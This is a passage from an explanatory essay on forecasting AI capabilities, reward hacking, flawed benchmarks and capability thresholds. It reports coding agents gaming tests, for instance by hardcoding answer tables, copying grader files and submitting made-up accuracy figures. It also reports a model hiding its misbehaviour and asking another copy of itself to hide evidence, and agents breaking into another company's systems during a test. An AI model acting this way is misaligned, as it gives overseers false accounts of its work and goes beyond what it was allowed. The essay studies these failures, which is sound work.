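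The arithmetic result is convincing, because a single set of outputs gave both curves. The counts from BIG-Bench are harder to interpret. If testers used those two metrics for most of the tasks, most of the jumps would show up under them whatever the cause. Several of the other metrics measure things like gender bias and probably apply to only a few tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues partly answer this by pointing out that BIG-Bench often scores the same task in several ways.

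Wei and colleagues anticipated part of the objection. They wrote that exact-match scoring might hide gradual improvement, and on six BIG-Bench tasks they found that loss was already improving while the scores stayed flat. But they couldn't predict from the loss when the scores would rise. They also noted that jumps occur on multiple-choice tests, so long answers can't be the whole explanation. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that right-or-wrong marking of these tests is also discontinuous, since a tiny change in probability can turn a wrong choice into a right one.

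*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if a finer measure shows it growing continuously. The answer depends on what people want to know. Researchers studying how networks learn have good reason to prefer the finer measure, but someone guarding a safe wants to know whether a burglar can produce the whole combination, because nine correct digits out of ten won't open it. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues that the quantity that matters for policy may be all-or-nothing.

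*Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) reports that researchers still disagree about whether abilities emerge suddenly. Since 2023, several groups have looked for jumps in ability that remain under a continuous measure and have found some.

### Thresholds in loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models from scratch on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They tested the models on twelve benchmarks and plotted the scores against loss instead of size. On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. These four were MMLU, a set of exam questions in English; its Chinese counterpart, C-Eval; and the English and Chinese versions of a set of school mathematics problems.

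The researchers trained 28 of the models on at most 500 billion tokens each, and all 28 stayed close to chance on the four hard benchmarks. Scores rose only in three longer runs, of 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens. A company that had trained only those 28 models would have had plenty of results but no sign that scores would rise at the threshold of 2.2.

Du and colleagues then repeated the analysis of the exam questions with continuous measures. The probability the models gave the right answer also stayed flat until the loss fell to the threshold. The Brier score did improve before that, but not because the models were learning any answers. For a multiple-choice question, the Brier score adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. A model that picks one of four options at random and puts all its confidence in it scores 0 a quarter of the time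 and 2 otherwise, for an average of 1.5. A model that gives every option 25% scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25², or 0.75. A model that switches from the first approach to the second therefore halves its average score without learning anything about the subject. While their loss was above the threshold, the models in the experiment never did better than 0.75.

This weakens the evidence from LaMDA, since its Brier score could have improved smoothly just because larger versions were less overconfident. Nobody can tell whether they also got better at the task without comparing their scores with those of a uniform guess.

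Du and colleagues found that scores rose gradually, rather than jumping, once the loss fell below 2.2. That threshold applies only to their text and tokenizer, so it can't be compared with OpenAI's published losses. Even a gradual rise can't be predicted by extrapolating from earlier scores, because nothing in the flat part of the curve indicates where the rise will begin.

### Luck in training

Nearly all studies of scaling train one model at each size, but Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained hundreds for *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2026). Models of the same size had the same data and settings and differed only in the seed, the number that starts the random-number generator. The seed determines a model's initial parameters and the order of its training data.

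Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. They trained 200 models at each model size. At many sizes the results fell into two groups, with some models adding the longer numbers well and others hardly at all. As model size increased, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. A researcher who trains only one model at each size will usually get the most common result and so see a jump.

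On a counting task with 250 random seeds, researchers could pick one seed that gave a sudden breakthrough and another that gave an almost straight line. The addition task also had a real threshold, since very successful runs first appeared when the models had three layers. But most runs didn't succeed until the models were considerably larger, so a researcher who trained only one model of each size would probably have placed the threshold too high.

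The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact-match scoring with a continuous measure, the model's loss on the worst token of each answer, so the scoring did not cause the split.

Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so the researchers approximated this with Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba. They took the version with half a billion parameters, replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random numbers, and trained it further on mixtures of news and MMLU questions, 80 times for each mixture. With 5% MMLU questions, most of the models scored near 0% on the test. With 10%, they split into a group near 0% and a group at 25% or more. With more than 20%, all 80 scored around 25% or better. A version with 1.5 billion parameters did so consistently with only 10%. The split in the smaller model also appeared in its loss,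 and was too clear to be due to chance.

However, random guessing on MMLU scores about 25%, so the models near 0% had not learned to give a valid answer, such as a letter from A to D. Luck therefore decided whether a model learned the format of the test, not whether it knew any law or chemistry. All 80 models also shared the rest of their parameters, so they were not 80 independent training runs. The experiments with small transformers are cleaner evidence that luck can decide whether a model acquires a skill, but the skill in those experiments was adding or counting.

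If the same is true of large models, it limits what even an ideal forecaster could predict. Suppose that one training run in five at a certain size would produce some dangerous skill. The best possible forecast is then a 20% chance that the skill will appear. If the company can afford only one run and the skill is missing, it has learned little about whether its next model of the same size will have it.

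### What changes inside the model

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines when a skill appears during training and why. It uses Pythia, a family of open models whose makers saved copies throughout training. The study covers five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds at each size.

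In one task, the model sees a string of numbers, then the same string without its last number, and has to supply the missing number. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, but all ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied a lot between seeds. The probability assigned to the right number, a continuous measure, stayed very small for much of training and then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next.

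The researchers traced this to attention heads, the parts of a transformer that determine which earlier tokens it uses at each position. Before the jump, the relevant heads spread their attention almost evenly over the text. After it, one head attended to the previous token and another to the number the model needed to copy. To test whether this change caused the jump, Baherwani and colleagues ran the copy of the model from just before the jump, but replaced the attention patterns in up to 16 of its heads with those from just after. The older copy then did nearly as well as the newer one, so it had already learned most of what the task required but not where to attend.

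An artificial task helps explain why such learning can be abrupt. Each output is 1 if an odd number of three particular inputs, out of sixteen, are 1, and otherwise 0. The model has to find out which three matter. If it has found only two, it can still do no better than guess, because the third changes the answer half the time. Partial progress therefore barely reduces the loss, which stays flat for long stretches before dropping suddenly. When the researchers biased the model's attention towards the right inputs from the start, it learned the task smoothly and almost at once.

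This is good evidence about simple skills in small models. Baherwani and colleagues say they don't know whether it extends to models above a billion parameters or to more sophisticated abilities. They also studied one prompt at a time. On other prompts for the same task the jump came at different times, so an average over many prompts would rise more gradually. They favour a hypothesis by Eric Michaud and others that a language model learns a very large number of small skills, each abruptly but at different times, and that these add up to the smooth curve for loss. If that is right, it would explain how loss can be predictable while individual skills are not.

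### Anticipating a skill by fine-tuning

Snell and colleagues found a way to get some warning before a skill appears. They fine-tuned models that were still at chance on a task, meaning that they trained them further on examples of that task. Models that were too weak to do it untrained could often do it after fine-tuning, and with more examples, even weaker models could. The researchers describe a model's score on a task as

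score = B + A × max(η − L, 0),

where L is the model's pretraining loss, B is the score from guessing, η is the loss at which the skill appears, and A measures how quickly the score rises after that. Fine-tuning raises η, so that the skill appears in models with higher loss. If D is the number of training examples,

η(D) = k(log D)^a + C.

They choose k, a and C to fit the fine-tuned models. Then they set D to the small number of examples that a user might put in a prompt, which gives a prediction for models without fine-tuning. In a hypothetical case, the skill appears at a loss of 2.4 after fine-tuning on 6,000 problems, and at 2.2 after 600. A model without fine-tuning, given only five examples in its prompt, would need a loss well below 2.2, and the fitted curve estimates how far below.

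On four benchmarks, including MMLU and the school mathematics problems, the predicted threshold was within 0.1 of the true one, and often much closer. In some cases the researchers could make the prediction using only models trained with a quarter of the compute at which the skill appeared.

A factor of four is small compared with the factor of 1,000 in OpenAI's coding forecast for GPT-4. The bigger limitation is that the method requires at least a few hundred examples of the skill. A developer worried about hacking can collect past attacks and fine-tune on them, but she can't do this for a skill that nobody has thought of. Still, for a danger that people can name, the method is more useful than waiting for the first model to score above chance.

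### A simulated attack with 32 steps

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a test that can be used to examine both sides of the debate. The test, called The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company's network. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes how the model has to explore the network, steal passwords and other credentials, move from machine to machine, and copy sensitive data out of a protected database. The attack has 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, so a tester can count partial progress as well as complete attacks. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it.

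AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* gives the results from April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the earlier models, completed 16 steps on average but never the whole attack. Mythos Preview completed 22 on average and was the first model to finish the attack, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts. Someone who counted only finished attacks would have seen a new ability appear suddenly, although the average number of steps completed had risen by six.

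The reasoning behind the mirage objection fits this quite well. Suppose every step is equally hard and a run ends at the first failure. An average of 16 steps then implies about a 95.3% chance of passing each step, so a model with that average should complete all 32 steps in about one attack in five (0.953^32 ≈ 0.21). An average of 22 steps implies about a 97.6% chance per step, which gives a completion rate of about 46% (0.976^32 ≈ 0.46). A small improvement on each step would thus have more than doubled the rate of complete attacks.

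But on these assumptions Opus 4.6 should have finished about twice in ten attempts, and it never did. That could be bad luck, which would happen about 9% of the time, or some steps could be much harder than others. An average of 16 steps alone is compatible with any success rate from zero (if every run got stuck after step 16) to one half (if half the runs finished and the other half failed at the first step).

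Mythos Preview's results suggest that the difficulty was indeed uneven. Its three complete attacks account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so the other seven attempts averaged only about 18, not much better than Opus 4.6. There seem to have been obstacles around the middle of the attack that only some runs got past.

The average number of steps had risen gradually, which gave some warning. With a budget of 10 million tokens per attempt, it went from 1.7 for GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 9.8 for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Anyone who followed these numbers could have expected a model to complete the attack eventually, but could not have predicted which one.

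AISI also tracks the length of the hacking tasks that the best models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long an expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May, reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both went well beyond what even the faster trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether this was an isolated jump or the start of a new trend. The test was also too easy for some models, since Mythos Preview succeeded every time on all six of the longest tasks.

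By May, AISI had also tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts are too few to be confident that this is a real improvement on the earlier 3. But the newer version, which kept the same product name, also completed a second simulated attack, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed it before, so a forecaster who expected new abilities only with new product names would have missed this one.

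These results come from small, undefended networks. The models did better when AISI let them use more tokens, so the step counts depend partly on how AISI elicited the models' abilities. AISI could count steps only because it had already thought of network attacks as a danger, built the simulation and split it into steps.

### Surprise without a jump

Suppose a river is rising by two centimetres an hour and the top of its bank is a metre above the water. Someone who has a gauge and knows the height of the bank can predict the flood two days ahead. A neighbour without this information will be surprised by the flood, even though the river has risen at a steady rate throughout.

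Schaeffer and colleagues showed that some abilities that seem to appear suddenly actually grow steadily. This is reassuring only if someone is measuring the right quantity and knows what level is dangerous. Researchers identified the right quantity for GPT-3's arithmetic only after the ability had appeared. AISI had a good measure for network attacks in advance, the number of steps completed, but still could not have predicted from an average of 16 steps when a model would first complete all 32. A new kind of ability may have no measure until someone has seen the ability and named it.

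The argument for catastrophe depends on a dangerous ability arriving before people are ready for it, whether or not it arrives suddenly. That could happen if the ability improved smoothly but nobody measured it, or if people measured it but its improvement sped up. The argument would therefore be only slightly weaker if every sudden jump reported in the literature turned out to be illusory.

Proving that the jumps are real would not establish the argument either, because an unpredicted ability can cause a catastrophe only if the makers also fail to notice it before the model can use it to do serious harm. The skills in Pythia appeared abruptly, but anyone testing each saved copy would have found them within a thousand or so training steps. A company that tests its models often, and for the right things, can discover unpredicted abilities while the model is still in the laboratory.

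## Saying in advance what counts as success

A company can test for the right things only if it has decided beforehand what they are. Before it trains a model to find flaws in software, for example, it has to choose what the training will reward, how to check the finished model, and how good at hacking the model may become before the company restricts it. If the company rewards the wrong thing, the model learns to do something nobody wanted. If it uses the wrong test, it may not notice the problem, or may reject a model that works. If it sets the hacking limit too high, it may release a model that it should have held back.

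### Goals and their proxies

The company wants secure software, but a training procedure can't measure security directly. Engineers therefore reward a proxy, a measurable stand-in such as the number of confirmed flaws the model reports. A model that can also edit the code could raise this number by adding flaws and then reporting them. Researchers call this specification gaming, which means meeting the stated criterion without doing what its designers intended. When the criterion is a reward, they usually call it reward hacking.

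People also game measures of success. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions universities that turned away their best-qualified applicants to look more selective, as well as a program that was supposed to win a boat race but went in circles collecting bonus points. The general rule is Goodhart's law, usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. Wiener had raised the same worry about machines in 1960.

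Goodhart's law doesn't explain why a measure fails. In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms, which can be illustrated with a program that scores written answers. First, the scores contain some random error, so the top-scoring answer probably owes part of its score to luck. If the errors vary as much as the real quality does, and both follow a bell curve, an answer that scores two points above average is on average only one point better. Second, the program may have learned from short answers that longer ones are better, and still reward length in fifty-page answers, where that may no longer be true. Third, length may go with quality only because well-informed people have more to say, in which case padding an answer doesn't improve it. Fourth, the writer may deliberately manipulate the scoring.

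With random error of this kind, true quality rises more slowly than the score suggests, but the other mechanisms can make it fall while the score rises.

### True reward as the proxy rises

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), the OpenAI researchers Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured such a fall in an experiment with language models. Companies often train a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer, and then train the language model to score highly on it. The researchers wanted to know how the true quality of the answers changes as this score rises. Asking people about every answer would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its judgements to serve as proxies.

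One way to pursue a proxy is to have the language model write n answers and keep the one with the highest proxy score. The larger n is, the harder the search pushes on the proxy. Gao and colleagues measured the push by how far the kept answers differ, as a group, from the model's ordinary ones. The standard measure of this is the KL divergence, which for this method is ln n − (n − 1)/n. If d is its square root, the true score R follows

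R(d) = d(a − bd).

Here a is how fast the true score rises at first, and b is how strongly further pursuit counts against it. The true score peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back at its starting level at d = a/b. The values of a and b depend on the proxy. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, chosen here only for illustration, the curve looks like this:

| Answers to choose from (n) | Distance (d) | True score (R) |
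| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The proxy score rises with each row of the table. Someone who watched only the proxy would think the last row was the best result, although a third of the real gain has been lost by then.

Gao and colleagues chose their formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it still held when they tried 60,000. The damage from pursuing a proxy can therefore be as predictable as loss. They also found that a and b change smoothly with the size of the proxy, so a developer could forecast the peak for a larger proxy. The formula for reinforcement learning is slightly different, d(a − b log d), but the true score again rises and then falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar pattern for training methods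 that don't use a separate reward model.

However, a developer can find the peak only by measuring the true score, and outside an experiment that means asking people. People's judgements are themselves a proxy. In an earlier OpenAI experiment, a robot hand learned from human feedback to place itself between the camera and a ball, so that it only appeared to grasp the ball. Gao and colleagues point out that their set-up leaves out this kind of error. They also warn that their formulas may fail for models that can manipulate the proxy on purpose, which theirs could not do.

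Developers can stop training early, or they can collect new judgements and train a new proxy as they go. How far they can safely go depends on how much data they have. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with newer models, using one with 70 billion parameters as the truth. They found that the best achievable improvement grows roughly as

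√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once K exceeds about log M, further pursuit gains nothing and may do harm. The formula fitted their results very closely, with up to 300,000 comparisons. It also implies that data buys safety slowly. When data is the limit, doubling the improvement requires raising M to the fourth power, which would turn 1,000 comparisons into a trillion.

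### Proxies that nobody could hack

A proxy that leaves things out might still be safe if pursuing it could never make matters worse. Skalse and colleagues worked out when this is possible. They call a rule for choosing actions a policy, and write J₁(π) for the true reward that policy π earns on average and J₂(π) for its proxy reward. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ for which

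J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

so that a switch from π′ to π raises the proxy and lowers the truth. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1 point. A proxy that gives a point only for the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner. A proxy that gives a point each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable even though it ignores the kitchen, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Any plan with a higher proxy score cleans at least one more of the two rooms that count, and the most it can leave out in exchange is the kitchen, so the owner is never worse off.

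This safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy is to toss a coin each day and clean the attic on heads, and another is to clean the kitchen every day. On average, the coin-tossing policy earns half a point a day on the proxy, while the kitchen policy earns nothing. But the kitchen policy is actually worth a full point a day, and the coin-tossing policy only half a point.

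Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If a system can adjust the probabilities of its actions freely, even within a narrow range, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the available policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. This is because average reward is a weighted sum of how often the system does each thing, and if two such sums have different weights, some small change in behaviour will raise one and lower the other. If the system has only finitely many policies to choose from, a useful unhackable proxy always exists, as it did for the robot that couldn't toss coins.

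The theorem is less alarming than it sounds because a single badly ranked pair of policies makes a proxy hackable. A reward for washing dishes counts as hackable if some policy would solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, but a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to find that policy. Skalse and colleagues say that their definition is arguably too strict, and that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". They had no measure of how likely training is to find the badly ranked pairs.

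*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition closer to what an engineer would worry about. It compares the system with a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. Reward hacking occurs only if a policy trained on the proxy ends up with a lower true reward than the base policy. No row in the table above meets this definition, because the true score never drops below its starting level of 0. With those values of a and b, it would drop below 0 only once the model had about 24 million answers to choose from. A company could therefore do a good deal of useless or mildly harmful optimisation without its counting as reward hacking.

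### More capable agents and sudden exploits

A system's ability partly determines whether it finds the bad policies. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine flawed proxies for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, responding to COVID, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and playing a video game. For each proxy they trained agents of different sizes. The largest network had from a hundred to ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest. On five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the agents became more capable, and on four of those five it fell abruptly at a certain size.

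In one of the traffic tasks, the agent controlled cars joining a highway from a side road, while simulated human drivers controlled the rest. The researchers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed, which seems similar. Smaller agents let their cars join, and the highway traffic slowed a little to make room. Larger agents stopped their cars on the side road indefinitely. Suppose there are twenty cars on the highway and one waiting to join. If the waiting car joins and everybody slows to 20 metres a second, the average speed is 20. If it stays stopped and the other twenty keep going at 25, the average is 23.8, so the agent earns more reward even though the waiting car never finishes its journey.

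A developer who had tested only the smaller agents would have seen nothing wrong with rewarding speed. Forecasters have the same trouble with emergent abilities, but here a new kind of failure appears at the threshold. The agents' skill could have been improving steadily until stopping the cars earned more of the speed reward, and then the true reward collapsed. Pan and colleagues conclude that extrapolating visible trends will not catch every case. They also tried to detect the change without access to the true reward, by comparing each agent's actions with those of a smaller agent that people had checked. Every detector they reported in detail did little better than chance on at least one task.

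The highway proxy was especially bad, the only one they describe that was negatively correlated with the true objective. But other proxies with a strong positive correlation also led to reward hacking. Four of the nine proxies did no harm at any model size, so a flawed proxy doesn't always do more harm as models become more capable.

Gao's experiment gives some reason to doubt the trend itself. When language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters were optimized for the same proxy, their true scores peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between proxy and true score was almost the same. But the experiment compared only two sizes, and both models were too weak to plan an exploit. Pan's agents were far smaller networks, but each could try strategies repeatedly in a simulator, where an exploit that raises the proxy score will eventually turn up. A current coding agent is in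 a similar position when it can run the tests on its own code without limit.

### Coding agents and their tests

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave current coding agents 30 large programming jobs, from a file reader to the core of an operating system. The agents could see a written specification and a set of tests, each of which checked one feature. The researchers hid other tests that combined these features, as a customer would. For a database, for example, the visible tests checked joining tables and grouping rows separately, and the hidden tests checked them together. A program that met the specification should pass both sets.

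The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, whichever model they used, and did much worse on the hidden ones. The gap was wider for longer programs. In the worst tenth of runs, it grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in length, although length explained only about a fifth of the variation. One agent, asked to write a compiler, which translates code into a form that a computer can run, instead wrote a 2,900-line table of the test inputs and their answers.

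Even the strongest models had a gap, but stronger models had smaller ones, which seems to contradict Pan's result. However, the SpecBench gap includes both gaming and honest failure. An agent might game the tests by building a lookup table, or it might write each feature honestly and fail to get them to work together. Stronger models fail less often in the second way, which could shrink the gap even if they looked for loopholes just as much.

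For *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) logged every command the models ran to look for deliberate shortcuts. In one task, a model had to search a long log file for certain records. The instructions didn't mention the file that the grading program used, but OpenAI's o3 found it and copied the answers. In another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero was supposed to train a small model and report its accuracy. It read the checking script, saw that it never opened the trained model, and submitted an empty file with made-up figures.

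Thaman tested 13 models, most of them from 2025 or earlier. The share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. It was only 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, which has the same basic design and pretraining as R1-Zero but much less reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that post-training caused the difference, though the two models' post-training also differed in other ways. Makers can prevent many exploits with simple changes. Removing the grader's files from the agent's reach and similar measures eliminated almost nine in ten exploits without reducing success. However, models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions, where an honest solution took more work.

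Copying an answer in a test is a harmless form of reward hacking. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) agree that most known reward hacking is benign and that developers can usually fix the objective afterwards. But they prove that, under certain conditions, a capable enough agent pursuing a fixed objective defined by outcomes will cause a catastrophe. Random or simple behaviour is safe under these conditions, because pushing the world into an extreme state takes skill. To make the objective safe, the designer would have to supply an impractically large amount of information about what people value. The proof assumes an agent that knows its environment and picks whatever policy scores highest, and nobody has shown that training turns a language model into such an agent. The proof also assumes that the objective stays fixed, whereas a developer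 who is watching can change it.

### Tests that reward cheating or reject correct work

Even with the right goal, the makers need a test that shows whether the model has met it. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the evaluation organisation METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take skilled people between a few minutes and a day. METR then estimates the task length, measured in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time.

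In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it planted code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained.

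The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure |

Suppose a model attempts a task ten times. It succeeds honestly three times, fails honestly three times and cheats its way to a pass four times. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the cheating attempts are left out, and 70% if they count as successes. If the model's limit is set at a 50% success rate, the task is too long for it under the first rule, exactly at its limit under the second, and well within its reach under the third.

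METR had decided in advance to count cheating as failure. That rule suits a customer who wants honest work, but a time horizon is supposed to measure capability, and a model that takes a shortcut might still have been able to do the task properly. Counting shortcuts as successes can overstate capability, because it treats finding the answer key as equivalent to writing the program. Excluding those attempts seems fair, but it left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR does not regard any of the three resulting figures as a robust measurement.

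Tests can also fail models that give correct answers. Companies long compared their models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems that models often got wrong. The Decoder reports in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. The audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems.

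The two faults make high scores hard to interpret. A programmer who solved every problem correctly, but not always in the way the tests required, could lose up to 16 points, while a model that remembered the published solutions would lose none. Above about 84%, a higher score could reflect better memory as easily as better programming. People had checked these problems by hand before the benchmark came out, which is what "Verified" refers to. The faults mattered little while models failed most of the problems anyway, but they began to matter once models were good enough that faulty tests caused most of the remaining failures.

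### The danger line

A company also has to decide in advance when a model is too dangerous to treat like the others. Developers do this with capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they promise to apply stronger safeguards. OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, has thresholds called High and Critical for several kinds of danger, including cyberattacks and AI that improves itself.

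When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it treated the model as High in cybersecurity as a precaution. Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* that on 7 August the company said it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra would reach the Critical level. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. On 1 September, it named Astra its first Critical model in cybersecurity in *Path to Astra*, and it began releasing the model two days later. Axios reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that only a small group of testers would get access to the model's full hacking abilities.

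So the company went from doubt to a declaration in 25 days. Such doubt is hard to avoid, because the two answers need very different evidence. Testers can show that a model is above the threshold by getting it to do the dangerous thing once or a few times, but to show that it is below, they have to show that nobody could get it to do so, even with better prompts, tools or further training. A company that waited for certainty would usually learn only afterward that it had crossed the threshold. OpenAI's pause in August shows a threshold working reasonably well without certainty, since the possibility of Critical capability was enough to bring stricter controls.

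OpenAI used the line to decide which safeguards to apply, and the release went ahead. Anyone who took "Critical" to mean "do not release" would have predicted the company's behaviour wrongly.

A threshold is also no more precise than the test behind it. If OpenAI had set a threshold at a time horizon of 50 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would have been below it when METR counted cheating as failure, and above it under either of the other rules. METR did conclude that Sol was below the Critical threshold for self-improvement, but it relied on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the general trend in AI capabilities. That conclusion was probably right, but it assumed that Sol was not very different from earlier models, and thresholds are needed most when a model is very different. Thresholds also cover only the dangers that somebody has thought to list.

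### Understanding what people mean

Much of the worry about misstated goals dates from when people expected to write an AI system's goal as a formula. Today's users type a request in English, and the model usually interprets it correctly. Barnett (2023) argues in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that this should change people's minds, particularly those of Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

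Yudkowsky wrote about a genie that is asked to get someone's mother out of a burning building and throws her out of it. Soares used a scene from *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room, which he called "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI. In both stories, the instruction leaves out most of what the person cares about, and human values seemed too complicated to write out in full. Barnett replies that GPT-4 would not make these mistakes. It generally does what people intend and gives reasonable answers to questions about right and wrong.

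Barnett argues that MIRI described two hard problems. One was to produce a function that can tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as a person can, in a form that people can inspect and use. The other was to get an AI to pursue the outcomes that the function rates highly. Barnett thinks GPT-4 largely solves the first problem, because anyone can describe an outcome to it and get a sensible verdict. A model that understood values but lied or stayed silent would not solve it. He doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, and he accepts that MIRI never claimed an advanced AI would fail to understand them. In his view, the complexity of human values shows only that an AI has to learn them from data, as it learns to recognise cats, and that people shouldn't try to program them by hand.

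This is a strong objection, and it has become stronger since 2023. In the highway example, a developer could now describe the larger agent's plan to a language model and ask whether the plan is a good way to shorten journeys. The model would almost certainly answer no, because the plan leaves a driver on the side road forever. Developers could check many proxies this way before training anything. Bensinger has conceded that he and Yudkowsky did not expect AI to handle language so well so early.

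MIRI had stated the main reply in its 2017 research agenda, which Barnett quotes, that a system clever enough to work out the intended goal will not necessarily pursue it. People know that evolution "intended" sex for reproduction, but they use contraceptives without feeling they have made a mistake. Similarly, a model could know exactly what its makers wanted from training and still be disposed to do something else that training happened to reward.

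The results for GPT-5.6 Sol support this reply. Some of its cheating might be a misunderstanding, since METR notes that a task's wording can affect how often a model cheats. But METR also reports that Sol concealed misbehaviour, and that in incidents inside OpenAI the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. A model that had merely misread its instructions would have no reason to hide anything. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a security test, apparently to learn how the test was scored, and it is hard to believe they thought the testers wanted this.

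Barnett could accept all of this, because he never said the second problem was solved. The remaining disagreement is over whether the first one is. If developers use a language model as a judge and train another model on its verdicts, those verdicts become a proxy, and the trained model will drift towards whatever the judge wrongly approves. Barnett answers that a judge as good as an ordinary person is a fair standard, and the one MIRI's own essays implied. That standard may be enough for a judge that gives advice, but Gao's curve is a reason to want more from a judge that supplies the reward, because it has to be right about the strange answers that the search turns up as well as typical ones.

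How much more depends on how strongly training optimizes for the judge's score and how often the makers check the judge against people's considered opinions. The makers no longer have to write down everything they value, and can tell a model in a sentence not to touch other people's servers. But training adjusts the model's parameters in response to a score, and if the model scores higher by ignoring that instruction, it will learn to ignore it unless somebody notices and changes the scoring.

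## What testing before use can and cannot show

Whether anyone notices a model's unexpected behavior in time depends largely on testing. Companies usually cite good test results as a reason to release a model, but these results can mislead if the test is too small, the testers don't bring out all of the model's abilities, the model behaves differently in real use, or the test leaves out something important. Testing can also cause damage. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked another company during an evaluation.

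### Rare failures

Imagine that a company sends a model 10,000 requests and finds nothing wrong with any of the answers. If each request independently has a chance p of causing a failure, the chance of a clean result on n requests is (1 − p)^n. The company wants to know how high p could be. By convention, statisticians stop at the value for which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

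Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 10,000 requests the upper bound is 0.03%, a rate that would produce 300,000 failures over a billion uses. The true rate could also be zero, and the test can't distinguish between the two. To bring the bound down to one failure per billion uses, the company would need three billion tests without a failure.

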